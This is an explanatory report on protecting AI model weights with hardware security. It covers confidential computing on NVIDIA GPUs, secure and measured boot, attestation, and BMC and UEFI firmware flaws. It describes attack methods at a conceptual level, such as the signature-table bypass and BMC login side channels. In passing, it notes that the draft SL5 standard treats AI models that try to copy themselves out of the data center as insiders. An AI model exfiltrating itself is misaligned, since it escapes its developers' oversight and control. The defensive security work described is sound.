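# Moving from hardware security and confidential computing into protecting AI chips

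## What are hardware security specialists asked to protect in an AI data center?

Hardware security is the part of computer security below the operating system. Its specialists work on processors, the firmware that starts them (low-level software stored on the device), and the circuit boards and cases around them. They have long worked for makers of phones, payment cards and servers. AI companies now need the same skills because their most valuable asset has to be in readable form inside chips that often belong to someone else.

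Hardware security specialists in an AI data center are asked to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. But it estimates that using a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, where a token is a word or part of one.

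OpenAI pointed out in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) that model weights must stay online to serve customers, and that researchers need them online too. Other valuable secrets can be kept offline, such as a certificate authority's root key in a vault or a cryptocurrency owner's keys in a "cold wallet."

### The path from storage to accelerator

An AI data center consists of servers in which one or two ordinary processors, the host, direct several AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. The machine that Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested had two Intel processors and eight NVIDIA GPUs. Before such a server can do inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers, the weights have to travel through it. Without special protection, the journey looks like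 this:

| Where the weights are | Form | Who can read them there |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage | Encrypted | Anyone who can also get the key, such as an administrator of the owner's cloud account, or the cloud provider |
| Host memory | Plain | The server's operator; another customer on the same machine who breaks out of their own share of it; someone with physical access |
| Link from host to accelerator | Plain | The operator; someone who taps the link |
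| Accelerator memory | Plain | The operator, through the host |

Encrypting stored model weights protects them only as well as access to the key is controlled. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an example on Amazon's cloud. An attacker takes over the model owner's administrator account, finds the encrypted files, looks up which key encrypted them, and edits the key service's policy so that the service will decrypt the files for the attacker. The attacker doesn't have to break the encryption. The cloud provider, which runs the key service, could get the weights without stealing an account. A thief who gets only the encrypted files can keep them in case the key leaks or the cipher is broken.

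The operator can access host memory through the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several customers' virtual machines. Both can normally access everything in memory.

At the end of the path, the accelerator has to read the weights to compute with them. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. So the weights stay unencrypted in the accelerator's memory while the model runs. On an unprotected server, host administrators can read and change that memory through address windows that connect the GPU to the rest of the machine (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*).

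*Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, notes that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware and laptops, where no feature of a data-center chip can protect them.

Confidential computing closes most of the openings in the table. It moves the work into a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that hides code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operator's software. In one version of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the weights enter a TEE on the host still encrypted. The program inside generates a new key pair and sends the key service a hardware-signed statement that identifies the program and includes the new public key. The key service checks the statement, encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only this program can decrypt it, and sends it back. The program then decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them before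 sending them to the accelerator, which has its own TEE.

### What a security claim rests on

The signed statement in that exchange is an attestation. It lets a remote party check what the hardware is and what software it has loaded before handing over anything secret. It doesn't show that the software is secure. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attackers could bring back a retired program with a known flaw. The old program would still attest correctly, and if the model's owner forgot to withdraw its access, the key service would give it the key.

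The "trusted computing base" is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, so the "trusted" parts are the ones that could undermine it. *Security Model*, published by the AI company Cohere, lists these parts for a service that hides customers' prompts and answers. Customers have to rely on the processor and the GPU with their firmware, an attestation service run by Intel, the process that builds the software, the software itself and its policy files, and their own computers. They don't have to rely on the cloud provider or on Cohere. Some of the low-level firmware is closed source, so customers can confirm which version is running but can't inspect it.

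A threat model is the set of attackers and attacks that a protection should withstand. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the strong but sensible assumption that an attacker completely controls every machine and network outside the TEE. Cohere's threat model covers a malicious operating system, a malicious insider at the cloud provider and an eavesdropper on the network. Some risk remains from attackers with deep physical access to the hardware, and Cohere acknowledges that the operator can stop the machine at any time. Products advertised as "confidential" computing can differ a good deal in the attacks they protect against.

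### Five levels of attacker

The scale that AI companies and policy researchers mostly use to describe attackers comes from RAND's 2024 study. It has five security levels, and each takes its definition from the attackers that a system at that level can probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random.
- SL2: professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target, including capable groups on low-priority jobs.
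- SL3: cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist organizations, and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4: the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than 100 of them a year.
- SL5: the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

RAND claims less for SL5 than for the other levels, asking only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, expertise years ahead of public knowledge, years to work and up to $1 billion. The draft standard also treats AI models that try to copy themselves out of the data center as a kind of insider.

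Hardware matters at every level (even at SL1, RAND calls for devices with a root of trust, explained below), but it becomes central at SL4. At that level, RAND stops relying on software assurances and general-purpose hardware at the critical points, and first asks for confidential computing. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach. The task force behind the draft standard wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

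RAND based its five-level security scale on the literature and interviews with 32 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are best read as informed opinion about attackers who are seldom caught. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the framework to research secrets, also with five levels.

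### Four kinds of expertise

Specialists in enclaves and confidential computing protect the middle of the path, from host memory across the link and into the accelerator. (An enclave is a protected region inside a TEE, though many people use the terms interchangeably.) On the host, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, among others, encrypt a whole virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds. Confidential computing is fairly mature on ordinary processors but still new on accelerators. The Substack explainer *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, dates Arm's TrustZone to 2004 and Intel's SGX to 2015, while the first GPU with confidential computing, NVIDIA's H100, got the feature in July 2023.

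Work on firmware and roots of trust protects a machine's startup process, before any model weights are loaded. A root of trust is the small piece of hardware and fixed code on which every later check depends. It verifies the first piece of firmware, which verifies the next, and so on. Each H100 also carries a unique secret key that NVIDIA burns into the silicon during manufacture, and the chip's attestations trace back to that key. If an attacker can corrupt the chain early enough, the machine may pass attestation even though it has been compromised. Gu and colleagues assume the attacker has several ways to try this, such as rewriting the GPU's firmware or going through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to run a server remotely. An attacker might also tamper with a model instead of stealing it. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland,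 2026) describes a demonstration by NVIDIA and Eclypsium, a firm that sells firmware security, of how a compromise of the infrastructure could alter a model's reasoning without conventional security tools detecting it.

Side channels are unintended sources of information, such as timing, power use or memory traffic, that reveal secrets. They matter wherever a chip handles readable weights, and also on encrypted links, because encryption hides a message's contents but not its size or timing. Gu and colleagues timed transfers between a protected virtual machine and an H100's control processor. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took markedly longer, so an observer could learn something about how much data was moving. This leak is small and falls far short of what an attacker would need to steal a model. Defenses against such leaks also limit honest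 users. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's confidential mode restricts precise timers and switches off detailed performance profiling, which engineers would otherwise use to tune their software.

Tamper resistance matters most at the accelerator itself, the last component on the path. It means keeping someone who has the chip in hand from opening, probing or altering it, or at least making the attempt show. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who strip the package to reach the wiring or memory inside. Gu and colleagues note that this is technically hard and quite likely to destroy the chip. Those obstacles would do little to deter a state with a billion dollars and a supply of spare chips, so the draft SL5 standard calls for tamper protection around both the computing cores and the memory, where data lies unencrypted.

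### Secrecy and verification

This expertise can serve two aims. One is secrecy, which means keeping an owner's weights and data from thieves. In a May 2024 post, OpenAI made an early public call for chip makers to provide this protection. It asked for accelerators that can prove they are genuine, weights that stay encrypted until they reach the GPU, and a unique identity in each GPU, so that only authorized parties' chips could decrypt a given model. OpenAI called the technology "nascent" and said its success was far from certain. Since then, NVIDIA has extended confidential computing to whole racks of 72 GPUs, and Google has built a service that uses a TEE for work on its own TPU accelerators (InfoQ, 2025). In October 2026, NVIDIA launched a version of confidential computing for dedicated servers in other companies' clouds, according to Jiemian News' *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026).

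The other aim is verification, which means letting outsiders check what an owner does with its chips. For example, a government that allowed the chips to be exported, or a party to an international agreement on AI, might want to know whether a chip is still in the country it was sold to, or whether the owner is using it to train a model it had promised not to train. A "hardware-enabled mechanism" is a function in or attached to a chip that helps to check or enforce such a rule.

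Attestation serves both aims. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, a customer can use it to confirm remotely that the program about to receive their data is the real inference program. A government inspector would want a similar signed statement about a different fact.

The threat models are much less alike. A cloud company that hosts someone else's weights generally wants the protection to work, though one of its technicians may not. A chip owner under inspection may want it to fail, and has the chip in its own building for years. The gaps in commercial confidential computing therefore matter more under inspection. It doesn't cover physical attacks on the chip package, and it doesn't guarantee availability. Gu and colleagues note that whoever controls the host can shut the service down at will. A model's owner can tolerate a shutdown because a server that is off doesn't leak weights,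 but an inspector who loses contact with a chip can't tell whether the cause is a power cut or a violation.

Some deployments will need both secrecy and verification. US policy now promotes the export of complete AI systems, and elsiejang1 expects this to put American models in data centers abroad, where local employees or state actors could threaten the weights. The model's developer would want to keep the weights secret, and the US government might well want to verify the chips. Any chip owner under inspection also has weights and data that it won't show the inspector, so a workable verification scheme has to keep those secret too.

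## How does an AI server prove that its firmware is genuine?

Before an owner releases model weights to a server, someone has to check that the server started with the firmware its makers intended. This check relies on secure boot, which blocks code without a valid signature, and measured boot, which records what the machine loaded so that a remote party can check it.

### The computers inside a server

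An AI server contains many small computers besides its main processors, and most of them run firmware of their own. A job advertisement, Anthropic's *Platform Hardware Security*, asks for secure boot on processors, management controllers, switches, peripherals and embedded microcontrollers. These are the main ones:

| Processor | What it does | What an attacker in control of it could do |
|---|---|---|
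| Main processor (CPU) | Runs boot firmware, usually built to the UEFI standard, then the operating system | Change the operating system before its defenses start |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Lets administrators run the server remotely | Rewrite firmware, change how the server boots, switch it off |
| Accelerator | Computes with the model weights | Read or alter the weights |
| GPU-board controller | Manages a board that holds several GPUs | Run code on the board, tamper with data, stop it working |
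| Network card | Moves data in and out, often straight to and from memory | Read or alter traffic, and possibly memory |
| Switch | Connects servers, or the GPUs in a rack | Copy, alter or block traffic between machines |

The BMC is the best example of how control of one part can undermine the rest. It runs even when the operating system is down, and ordinary security software can't inspect it. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes a study in which the company's researchers took apart a BMC firmware package that is common in data centers and found 18 vulnerabilities. *Lights Out* (2026), a Black Hat conference presentation, dates the study to 2023.

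One of these was a timing side channel. The BMC compared a login name letter by letter and stopped at the first wrong one, so its response time revealed how many letters were right. Once the researchers had a valid name, they could use a weakness from 2013 to get a hash of the password and crack it offline. They then wrote from the BMC directly to the chip that stores the main processor's firmware and settings, and turned off Secure Boot.

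Attacks can also go from the host to the BMC. Cloudflare explained that malware on the host could read and write the BMC's memory on two chips, the AST2400 and AST2500.

An attacker who controls the BMC may be able to reach the GPUs too. In September 2025, GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, recorded a flaw in NVIDIA's GB200, GB300 and B300 systems that let anyone with administrator access to the BMC gain administrator access to the GPU board's controller. GCVE (2025) had recorded the same kind of flaw in NVIDIA's older eight-GPU Hopper systems that March. NVIDIA released a software update for the newer systems (*Security Bulletin*, 2025). An attacker would first have needed control of the BMC, but NVIDIA's own study showed that this can be quite easy to get.

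### Secure boot

Secure boot builds on the root of trust and puts a digital signature behind each check:

1. The processor starts from the root of trust's fixed code, which can recognize the manufacturer's public key.
2. The fixed code loads the first piece of updatable firmware and computes its hash. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a short number, and any change to the input gives a different number.
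3. The code uses the public key to check that the manufacturer signed that hash.
4. If the signature is valid, the firmware runs and checks the next piece in the same way. If not, the machine stops or loads a recovery copy.

UEFI Secure Boot covers the later steps on the main processor, up to the operating system. The firmware keeps one list of signers it accepts and another of programs it must refuse even if they are validly signed.

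The signature check has to cover exactly the code that will run, which is easy to get wrong. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes such a mistake in BMC firmware from Supermicro, a large server maker. Each update image included a table listing the regions that the signature covered. The BMC read the table, hashed those regions and compared the result with the signature. An attacker could copy the original code to an unused part of the image, edit the table to point there, and put malicious code in the original place. The BMC would then hash the genuine code but later run the malicious code.

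NVIDIA's researchers found the first version of this flaw, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025 that restricted what the table could contain. Ivanov's team at the security company Binarly got around the fix by placing a second table ahead of the real one. The team also found a similar flaw on a Supermicro board whose documentation advertised a root of trust for the BMC. On that board, the startup check covered only the bootloader, the small program that loads the rest, so the team's modified operating-system kernel ran without being checked.

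The attack requires administrator access to the BMC, but it lets an intruder stay permanently. Supermicro confirmed both flaws. In January 2026 it announced two more weaknesses in its signature checks, and Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro BMC safety instructions January 2026* rates them as high risk. Ivanov tested general-purpose server boards, but AI servers rely on the same kind of update check.

### Measured boot

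Measured boot doesn't block anything. Before each piece of code runs, the piece before it computes its hash and adds that hash to a register. The register sits in protected hardware, such as a separate security chip known as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Software can't write a value of its choice into the register. It can only extend the existing value by this rule:

R(i+1) = H(R(i) || H(component i))

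Here R(i) is the register's value before component i loads, H is the hash function, and || means joining two values end to end. Real systems use hash functions with outputs of 256 bits or more. A toy version with two-digit numbers is easier to follow. To hash a joined pair, treat it as a four-digit number, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. Assume that the three components have hashes of 17, 42 and 88, and that an attacker alters the second one, which changes its hash from 42 to 59:

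| Component | Genuine hash | Register afterwards | Hash after tampering | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 00 | | 00 |
| 0: boot firmware | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 1: operating system loader | 42 | 93 | **59** | 13 |
| 2: operating system kernel | 88 | **76** | 88 | **30** |

In the genuine run, joining 17 and 42 gives 1742, which leaves a remainder of 93. Joining 93 and 88 gives 9388, which leaves 76. The kernel is the same in both runs, but the altered loader changes the final value from 76 to 30. The final value also depends on loading order, so the genuine components would give 71 if the kernel loaded before the loader.

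The toy rule is too weak to use because an attacker who altered the loader could get the record back to 76 by loading a last component with a hash of 37. With a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a component that would return the record to its expected value.

The final value shows that something changed but not what, so the machine also keeps a log of the individual hashes. A verifier can apply the same rule to the logged hashes and check that the result matches the register's value. No earlier code exists to measure the first piece, so measured boot also depends on the root of trust.

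### Identity in layers

A register value on its own proves little, because any machine could report a number it had copied from a good one. The device needs a key to sign its report with, and ideally a key that changes if the firmware does. This is what DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) provides. The chip holds a secret number that only its fixed startup code can read. At each startup, that code mixes the secret with the hash of the first firmware layer to make a new secret, locks the original away until the next restart, and hands over only the new one. Each layer then does the same for the next:

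S(i+1) = F(S(i), H(layer i+1))

Starting from the chip's original secret, S(0), each layer's secret is computed from the previous one with a one-way function, F, so a later layer can't work backwards to an earlier secret. Each layer makes a signing key from its secret and certifies the next layer's key. This creates a chain of certificates from the manufacturer to the running firmware.

An attacker who changes a layer gets a different secret and can't sign as the genuine version. DICE also helps if a flaw leaks a layer's secret, because installing a fixed version of that layer produces a new secret, and a verifier can stop accepting the old key.

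Devices report their measurements through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a common language for hardware components. NVIDIA's GPUs also use SPDM when they set up an encrypted link to a confidential virtual machine. A typical exchange goes as follows:

1. The verifier and the device agree on a protocol version and on algorithms.
2. The device sends its certificate chain, and the verifier checks that it leads back to a manufacturer it accepts.
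3. The verifier sends a fresh random number and asks for the measurements.
4. The device returns them with a signature that covers both the measurements and the random number, so an attacker can't replay an old answer.

Data-center operators and their customers may also want device identities that don't depend on the manufacturer's certificates. The program for the Open Compute Project's October 2026 summit includes a proposal for this from Google and AMD (CHIPS Alliance, 2026). A device would generate a new key and prove that the key belongs to that device in its measured state. The operator would then issue its own certificate. Until now, operators have had to do this differently for each vendor.

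### Admitting or refusing a machine

To decide whether to trust a machine, the verifier should check the certificates and the random number, compare each measurement with a reference value from the firmware's maker, and reject versions with known flaws. It should also check settings, such as whether debugging is off. If everything passes, the verifier issues a short-lived credential that lets the machine join the cluster or request keys. If not, the machine stays on an isolated network until someone reinstalls its firmware or inspects it. These checks are reliable only if an attacker can't forge the attestation itself.

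Keeping the reference values current is probably the hardest part in practice. A large operator may run several legitimate versions of dozens of firmware images. An ordinary update can lock out good machines if the list of accepted values is too strict, but a list that is too loose lets in old, vulnerable versions.

BMC firmware is harder to verify because it usually comes as one large signed image, and nobody can update or measure one package inside it without re-signing the whole image. Engineers from Microsoft and KonaSense have proposed measuring each package separately, combining the results into one value that the TPM records, and listing every package in a public log that nobody can rewrite. An operator could then see which package had changed. Hardware makers also lack a common way to describe such evidence. Participants at a January 2026 workshop called for shared vocabularies and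 trust models (Rekhi, Goren and Guo, 2026, *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards*).

### Open designs and outside reviews

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into a larger chip. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022. *Caliptra* (2025), from CHIPS Alliance, the open-source hardware group that hosts the project, lists CPUs, GPUs and solid-state drives among the design's targets. The surrounding chip has to measure the code and configuration it boots with and record those measurements in Caliptra, which then serves as the basis for the chip's attestations.

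Caliptra 1.0 covered identity and measurement. Version 2.1, from October 2025, is a full security subsystem that also handles recovery and supports cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft post (Bryankel, 2025), puts the subsystem's size at about 1.64 million logic gates, a tiny share of a modern GPU. Version 2.2, on the program of the October 2026 summit, can also deliver firmware to a device over USB at startup.

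It's much harder to tell which accelerators contain Caliptra. In an early report, *Caliptra*, SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require it in all computing, networking and storage-controller chips for their data centers. Bryankel claims "broad adoption" but names no accelerator. Axiado names a product with Caliptra 1.0 as an option, but it's a chip that controls a server platform, not an accelerator. Adoption in accelerators seems likely, since AMD, Google and NVIDIA are all on the project's steering committee. A buyer should still ask which version a chip contains and how the maker connected it to the rest of the chip. CHIPS Alliance leaves much of that integration work outside Caliptra's specification.

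Google and partners launched OpenTitan, an older open project, in 2019, and the nonprofit lowRISC manages it. It's best known as a design for a separate security chip on the circuit board. That chip can check the board's firmware, but it can't detect what an accelerator loads internally unless the accelerator reports it. OpenTitan's use in accelerators is even harder to document than Caliptra's. lowRISC has also worked on testing the Caliptra 2.2 design.

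The Open Compute Project, in which data-center operators and their suppliers share hardware designs, also runs two schemes for judging devices. S.A.F.E., from 2023, sets out how approved outside firms should review firmware and hardware. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) stresses that no device passes or fails. A report shows only that a competent review took place and what it found.

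S.O.L.I.D., whose first version came out in January 2026, adds the missing requirements. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article that also promotes a review service, sets out several that apply to accelerators:

- They need a root of trust that resists side channels and fault injection, which means disturbing a chip to make it skip a check.
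- Their firmware must have signatures that withstand quantum computers.
- They must block a return to older firmware.
- They must report measurements through SPDM 1.5 or later.

The industry may not be ready for the last requirement. In August 2026, the CHIPS Alliance program still described features that it expected SPDM 1.5 to gain. The rules also let a reviewer explain why a device that misses a requirement is still secure, so a buyer has to read the report for the exact device and firmware version.

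### A flaw in approved firmware

Outside reviews don't rule out serious flaws in a supplier's products. AMI (2025), which supplies firmware to many server makers, called itself the first and only independent firmware vendor with S.A.F.E. approval, after two in-depth audits. The same year, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a severe flaw in AMI's MegaRAC software for BMCs. The audits may not have covered the flawed software, since a review covers particular products and versions.

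The MegaRAC flaw let anyone who could reach the BMC's management interface skip the login. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* explains that an attacker could make the BMC treat a web request as coming from its own server just by altering a header. The attacker then had full control and could install malware, rewrite firmware, restart the server endlessly or damage it with excess voltage. Greenbone lists the HPE Cray XD670, a GPU server for AI work, among the models the attack worked on.

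AMI issued a patch, which each server maker then had to build into its own update. In June 2025, the flaw became the first in a BMC to be added to the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Federal agencies had until July 16, 2025 to apply the fix or stop using the product, according to NIST's record, *CVE-2024-54085*.

The problem goes well beyond AMI. In August 2026, the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs from HPE, Dell, Lenovo and others, and found about 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. The usual advice, as in InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026), is to put BMCs on a separate management network with strong passwords and current firmware.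 Fewer people can then attempt an attack, but an insider or intruder on that network may still reach thousands of machines.

### Genuine firmware can still be vulnerable

A signature shows who approved a piece of firmware, and a matching measurement shows that the machine loaded it. Neither would have revealed an 18-year-old flaw in EDK II, the open-source code that most hardware makers use to build UEFI firmware. *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers at the two companies independently found the flaw in 2026 using AI models.

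The flaw affects servers that load their operating system over the network, a common way to set up many machines at once. An attacker who can reach a server during this short loading step can send it oversized error messages that overflow a fixed-size area of memory. The overflow at least crashes the server, and an attacker who knows the exact firmware build can use it to run code. In the lab, Google's researchers used this to disable the firmware's signature checks and start an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still on.

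Measured boot might not help much either. The attack changes code in memory after the machine has hashed the firmware, so the firmware's own measurement would stay correct. The attacker would then control the code that measures everything loaded afterwards and could in principle record false hashes.

A fix for this kind of flaw passes through several organizations before it reaches a server. The EDK II project publishes the corrected code, firmware suppliers such as AMI and Insyde adopt it, server makers build and test an update for each model, and operators install it. The affected package had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023. Google and Anthropic had planned to keep the flaw secret until January 2027, but AMI published a proposed fix in September 2026 that described it. The project had to issue its warning early, on October 22, according to Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In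 UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026). At the start of December, updates were still arriving model by model, and Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warned that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines. Operators waiting for an update could turn off network booting where they didn't need it.

Some genuine firmware contains tools that attackers can misuse. CERT Coordination Center's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash* (2026) describes a diagnostic program that can read and change memory before the operating system starts. Firmware is supposed to remove this program from the boot menu when Secure Boot is on. On some Gigabyte systems, an attacker with full rights on the operating system could add several menu entries for it, and the removal code missed some of them. AMI, Cisco and Insyde reported being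 affected too.

Patching alone doesn't solve the problem, because the old code still has a valid signature. CERT Coordination Center's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) warns that attackers can bring a vulnerable signed program to any machine that accepts its maker's certificate. Administrators have to add each such program to the list of those that Secure Boot refuses to run. Firmware needs similar protection against downgrades, but one of the Supermicro boards that Ivanov tested accepted a downgrade from version 01.04.15 to 01.02.33. An operator's verifier needs a minimum acceptable version for every device, and someone has to raise it whenever a new flaw is discovered.

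## How does confidential computing work on a data-center GPU?

Even if a server's firmware is genuine, the model weights still have to be copied from the host to the GPU and stay there in readable form while the model runs. Confidential computing on a GPU is meant to prevent the server's operator from accessing the weights at either stage.

### Why protecting the main processor isn't enough

The host CPU's TEE encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory, so the hypervisor and attached devices can read only ciphertext.

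Disks and network cards only store or carry data, so the virtual machine can encrypt the data before handing it over. A GPU, however, has to compute with readable data. If only the main processor had a TEE, the virtual machine would have to send readable weights over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices, and into GPU memory that host administrators can access.

The GPU therefore needs its own TEE and an encrypted path to the virtual machine. Researchers proposed this well before NVIDIA sold it. Graviton, a 2018 design, changed the part of the GPU that receives commands, but its designers could test it only in emulation because they couldn't alter NVIDIA's chips.

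NVIDIA has published only overviews of its design, and much of the code is closed. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed the details by adding monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepting calls from its closed software, and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. Their tests used one H100 at a time, attached to a confidential virtual machine on AMD processors. Their account of what happens inside the GPU is partly inference.

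### The security engines on the chip

Several small processors and data movers on the H100 share the security work:

| Engine | Job in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts first and checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU, agrees on keys with the driver and receives its commands |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Checks signed commands, wipes memory, and probably sets up the protected memory and signs attestation reports |
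| Copy engines | Move data in and out of protected memory, decrypting and encrypting it on the way |

NVIDIA's own sources conflict on which engine handles attestation. It is the FSP in a company talk but SEC2 in the patents. The difference doesn't affect security because both engines are inside the trusted boundary.

### Starting in confidential mode

Start-up goes roughly like this:

1. Someone switches the GPU to confidential mode. The GPU can keep this setting in an attached memory chip, and it takes effect only after a reset.
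2. The FSP starts from fixed code, which checks the FSP's own firmware. On boards with a separate root-of-trust chip, that chip checks the firmware too.
3. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, places the GSP's firmware in ordinary unprotected memory and tells the FSP where to find it. The host could tamper with the firmware there, so the FSP copies the first piece, checks its signature and only then runs it. That piece copies and checks the rest.
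4. The GSP and the driver agree on encryption keys.
5. The virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation. If it passes, the user can mark the GPU as ready for work.

Confidential mode also turns on a firewall that limits the host's access to the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations that configure it. Normally, host administrators can read and change these registers. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's whole 16 MB register window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned data. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned data. Some registers have to stay open for managing the GPU, but NVIDIA hasn't documented what most of them do, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the 1,042 reveal sensitive information.

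### The session between virtual machine and GPU

The driver and the GSP set up their session through SPDM, which produces a shared master secret. From it they derive 44 keys: six for traffic with the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines. Each of the eight logical copy engines has four keys, two for ordinary programs and two for the operating system, with one key in each pair for each direction of transfer.

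Each channel also has a counter that goes up with every message. If an attacker records an encrypted message and resends it later, the counter no longer matches and the GPU rejects the message.

### Encrypted transfers through staging buffers

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, and the virtual machine can't directly read the GPU's protected memory. They exchange data through a staging buffer, a stretch of ordinary memory that both can use and the host can read. To load model weights:

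1. The virtual machine holds the readable weights in its private memory.
2. NVIDIA's software encrypts a chunk of them with a session key and adds a tag that will reveal any change.
3. It writes the encrypted chunk to the staging buffer.
4. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the chunk over PCIe, checks the tag and decrypts the chunk into protected memory.

Results return by the same path in reverse. Gu and colleagues had to infer this path for weights, because it runs inside the closed part of CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform for programming GPUs. Asad and Grunseid later confirmed part of it by counting decryption calls while 8.25 GiB of data moved from a GPU to a virtual machine. They counted 17,505 calls, which handled 8.44 GiB in pieces of about 517 KB.

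### The protected region of GPU memory

Decrypted weights go into the Compute Protected Region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory. The firewall keeps the host out of this region. Once one of the GPU's computing units has used the region, that unit can't access memory anywhere else, so a program on the GPU can't write the weights to an open area. Only the copy engines can move data out, and they encrypt it first.

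When the virtual machine frees some of this memory, SEC2 overwrites it with zeros. During a reset, SEC2 deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can access it again.

The weights are in readable form inside the protected region. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, agree with Gu and colleagues that access control protects this memory, not encryption. Asad and Grunseid therefore seem to be wrong when they describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory too. The firewall does not protect against someone tapping the memory's wiring.

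For the H100, the protections add up as follows:

| Data | Protection |
|---|---|
| The virtual machine's private memory | Encrypted |
| Weights, prompts and results crossing PCIe | Encrypted, with tampering detectable |
| Contents of commands to the GSP | Encrypted |
| Headers and queue positions of those commands | Readable, and partly open to tampering |
| Memory-wiping commands | Signed but readable |
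| SEC2's signals that a job is finished | Unprotected |
| The GPU's protected memory | Access control only |
| Traffic between GPUs | Unencrypted |

The signals from SEC2 are unprotected because that engine can decrypt but can't encrypt. Gu and colleagues couldn't find out why NVIDIA built it that way.

### How the GPU attests

A model's owner needs evidence about both the confidential virtual machine and the GPU. For the GPU, the verifier usually runs inside the virtual machine and starts with a chain of five certificates that leads from the individual chip to NVIDIA. The driver supplies some of these certificates, so the verifier substitutes its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate in case the driver is compromised. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates have been revoked.

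The GPU's signed report contains 64 measurement records. The verifier checks them against NVIDIA's reference values for that driver and firmware version, and fails the GPU if any record doesn't match.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a remote service that can check the GPU and processor evidence together. The check typically happens once at startup, so it doesn't slow down individual requests, but it can't detect a later compromise. The owner depends heavily on NVIDIA, which certifies the chip, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service.

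### From Hopper to Blackwell to Vera Rubin

Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's fast NVLink connections and through chips called NVSwitches. NVIDIA's three generations of confidential GPUs differ mainly in how they protect this traffic.

On Hopper GPUs such as the H100 and H200, the first software releases let a confidential virtual machine use only one GPU. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe, a mode that supports several. It encrypts traffic between the host and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted for speed. The whole group of connected GPUs is therefore assigned to one customer, so no other customer shares the links. Someone able to tap the links or switches could still read the traffic.

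Blackwell GPUs, which include the B200 and B300, encrypt NVLink traffic. The host can also divide the shared NVLink fabric into partitions of one, two, four or eight GPUs for different customers. On an eight-GPU B300 server, Yin and Wang ran two confidential virtual machines at once, each of which could see only its own two GPUs. In a two-GPU partition, data moved between the GPUs at 510 GB/s, dozens of times faster than between the virtual machine and a GPU. They didn't run work across all eight GPUs, but Asad and Grunseid did on B200s.

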